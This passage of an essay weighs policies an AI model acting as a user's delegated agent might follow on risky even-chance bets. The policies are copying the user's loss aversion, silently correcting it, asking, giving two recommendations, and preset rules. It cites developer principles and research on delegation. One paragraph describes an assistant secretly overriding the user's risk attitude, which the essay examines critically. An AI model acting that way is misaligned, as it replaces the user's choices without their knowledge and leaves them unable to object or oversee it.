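The benchmark used only even chances, so it can't show whether models overweight small probabilities. The earlier test by Mazyaki and colleagues suggests that a prompt can move most models away from neutral. A user who gives no such prompt will often get an assistant that takes more risk than they would.

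### Published rules and choice engines

Developers have published general principles relevant to this question. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec bar the company's models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda, including by "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", and ask them to point out when a plan may conflict with the user's long-term goals. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 tells Claude to respect "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". It also says that if a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally favour the user's autonomy over their welfare.

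Both documents give reasons not to describe a bet selectively to get the user to accept it. Their principles are less helpful when an offer expires at midnight and the user is asleep, because the agent then makes a decision about the user's life whether it accepts or refuses.

Sunstein argues for more correction in *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024). He thinks AI "choice engines" could save people money and time and prevent illness by making up for missing information and for biases that leave them worse off later. Suppose a car costs $1,000 less than another but uses $300 more fuel a year. Over ten years it costs $2,000 more, and a buyer who looks only at the price would probably be glad to hear this. Sunstein wants people to remain largely free to choose, since they care about different things.

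He also warns that self-interested companies could use such engines to exploit the biases they claim to correct, and that the engines may have biases of their own. In the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, people moved towards whichever recommendation they saw, cautious or aggressive, which supports the worry about influence.

Sugden's criticism of purified preferences raises a more basic difficulty. A fuel bill or an energy tariff can be checked in money, but no such check shows that refusing the coin flip is a mistake. A choice engine therefore has good grounds for correcting a user's arithmetic or their belief about the odds, but much weaker grounds for setting λ to 1.

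### What each policy costs on the coin flip

For the simpler user, whose λ is 2.25, the easiest policy is to copy the user's attitude and refuse each offer. This is right if the user's loss aversion is a value, but if it is an error, the user gives up an average of $25 per offer, or $2,500 over a hundred offers. Copying also repeats any mistake the assistant made in measuring λ. And it keeps the user's narrow bracketing, judging each flip separately, even if the user would gladly accept the hundred flips as a series.

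An assistant that silently corrects the user's loss aversion accepts the bet. The user then gains $25 on average if λ is an error, but suffers the equivalent of a $37.50 loss if it is a value. The user doesn't know about the policy, so they can't say it is wrong, and the assistant gets no evidence about which it is. Half of users would lose $100 on the first flip and might discover the policy that way. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that people may refuse responsibility for an assistant's action if it is much riskier than anything they can identify with.

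Explaining and asking avoids the secrecy but takes time, nearly seven hours a year for two hundred offers at two minutes each. Many people still seem to want some control. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, including some in personal finance. Respondents often wrote that they wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final decision. The survey asked about imagined uses, so it can't show how long people would put up with being asked.

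The explanation and the timing of the question can also sway the answer. Humphrey and Kruse's subjects changed their minds in both directions, depending on whose argument they read. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, an assistant could tell the user how likely that result was and ask whether they still want decisions like this one. Asking only after losses would probably make users more cautious, so the assistant should ask after some wins as well.

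The assistant could give both recommendations, to decline the bet if the user wants to keep giving losses extra weight and to accept it if they want the highest average payoff. This is the most transparent policy because the user can see that the disagreement is about λ, the weight on losses, and not about the coin. But it returns the decision to someone who may have delegated it to avoid deciding, and the user may favor whichever recommendation comes first. Like asking the user, it fails when they can't be reached.

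A rule that the user set earlier works even then. For example, the user might tell the assistant to accept independent even-chance bets that risk no more than $100 and could win at least 1.4 times the stake, and to stop if net losses reach $500. The assistant would then accept the coin flip. Over a hundred such offers, it would have about an 18 percent chance of reaching the loss limit and stopping early, and it should tell the user about this chance when the user sets the rule.

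A narrow rule also reduces how much the user has to trust the agent. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that handing every possible decision to an agent is rational only if its values are almost identical to the user's. Handing over a limited class of decisions can be worthwhile even if their values differ, as long as the agent knows more or can do more than the user. The proof assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, which many users don't, so it is only a rough guide here.

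Rules take some effort to set up and go out of date. A user who loses their job may no longer be able to afford a $500 loss, and the assistant should ask again when it learns of this. The user must also choose the 1.4, and an assistant that suggests a figure will influence the answer. The assistant can reduce that influence by asking for the smallest win that would make the user risk $100, without suggesting an answer. If the user says $225, the assistant should show them what a hundred bets at $150 would look like, ask once whether they want to change the number, and then keep to their answer.
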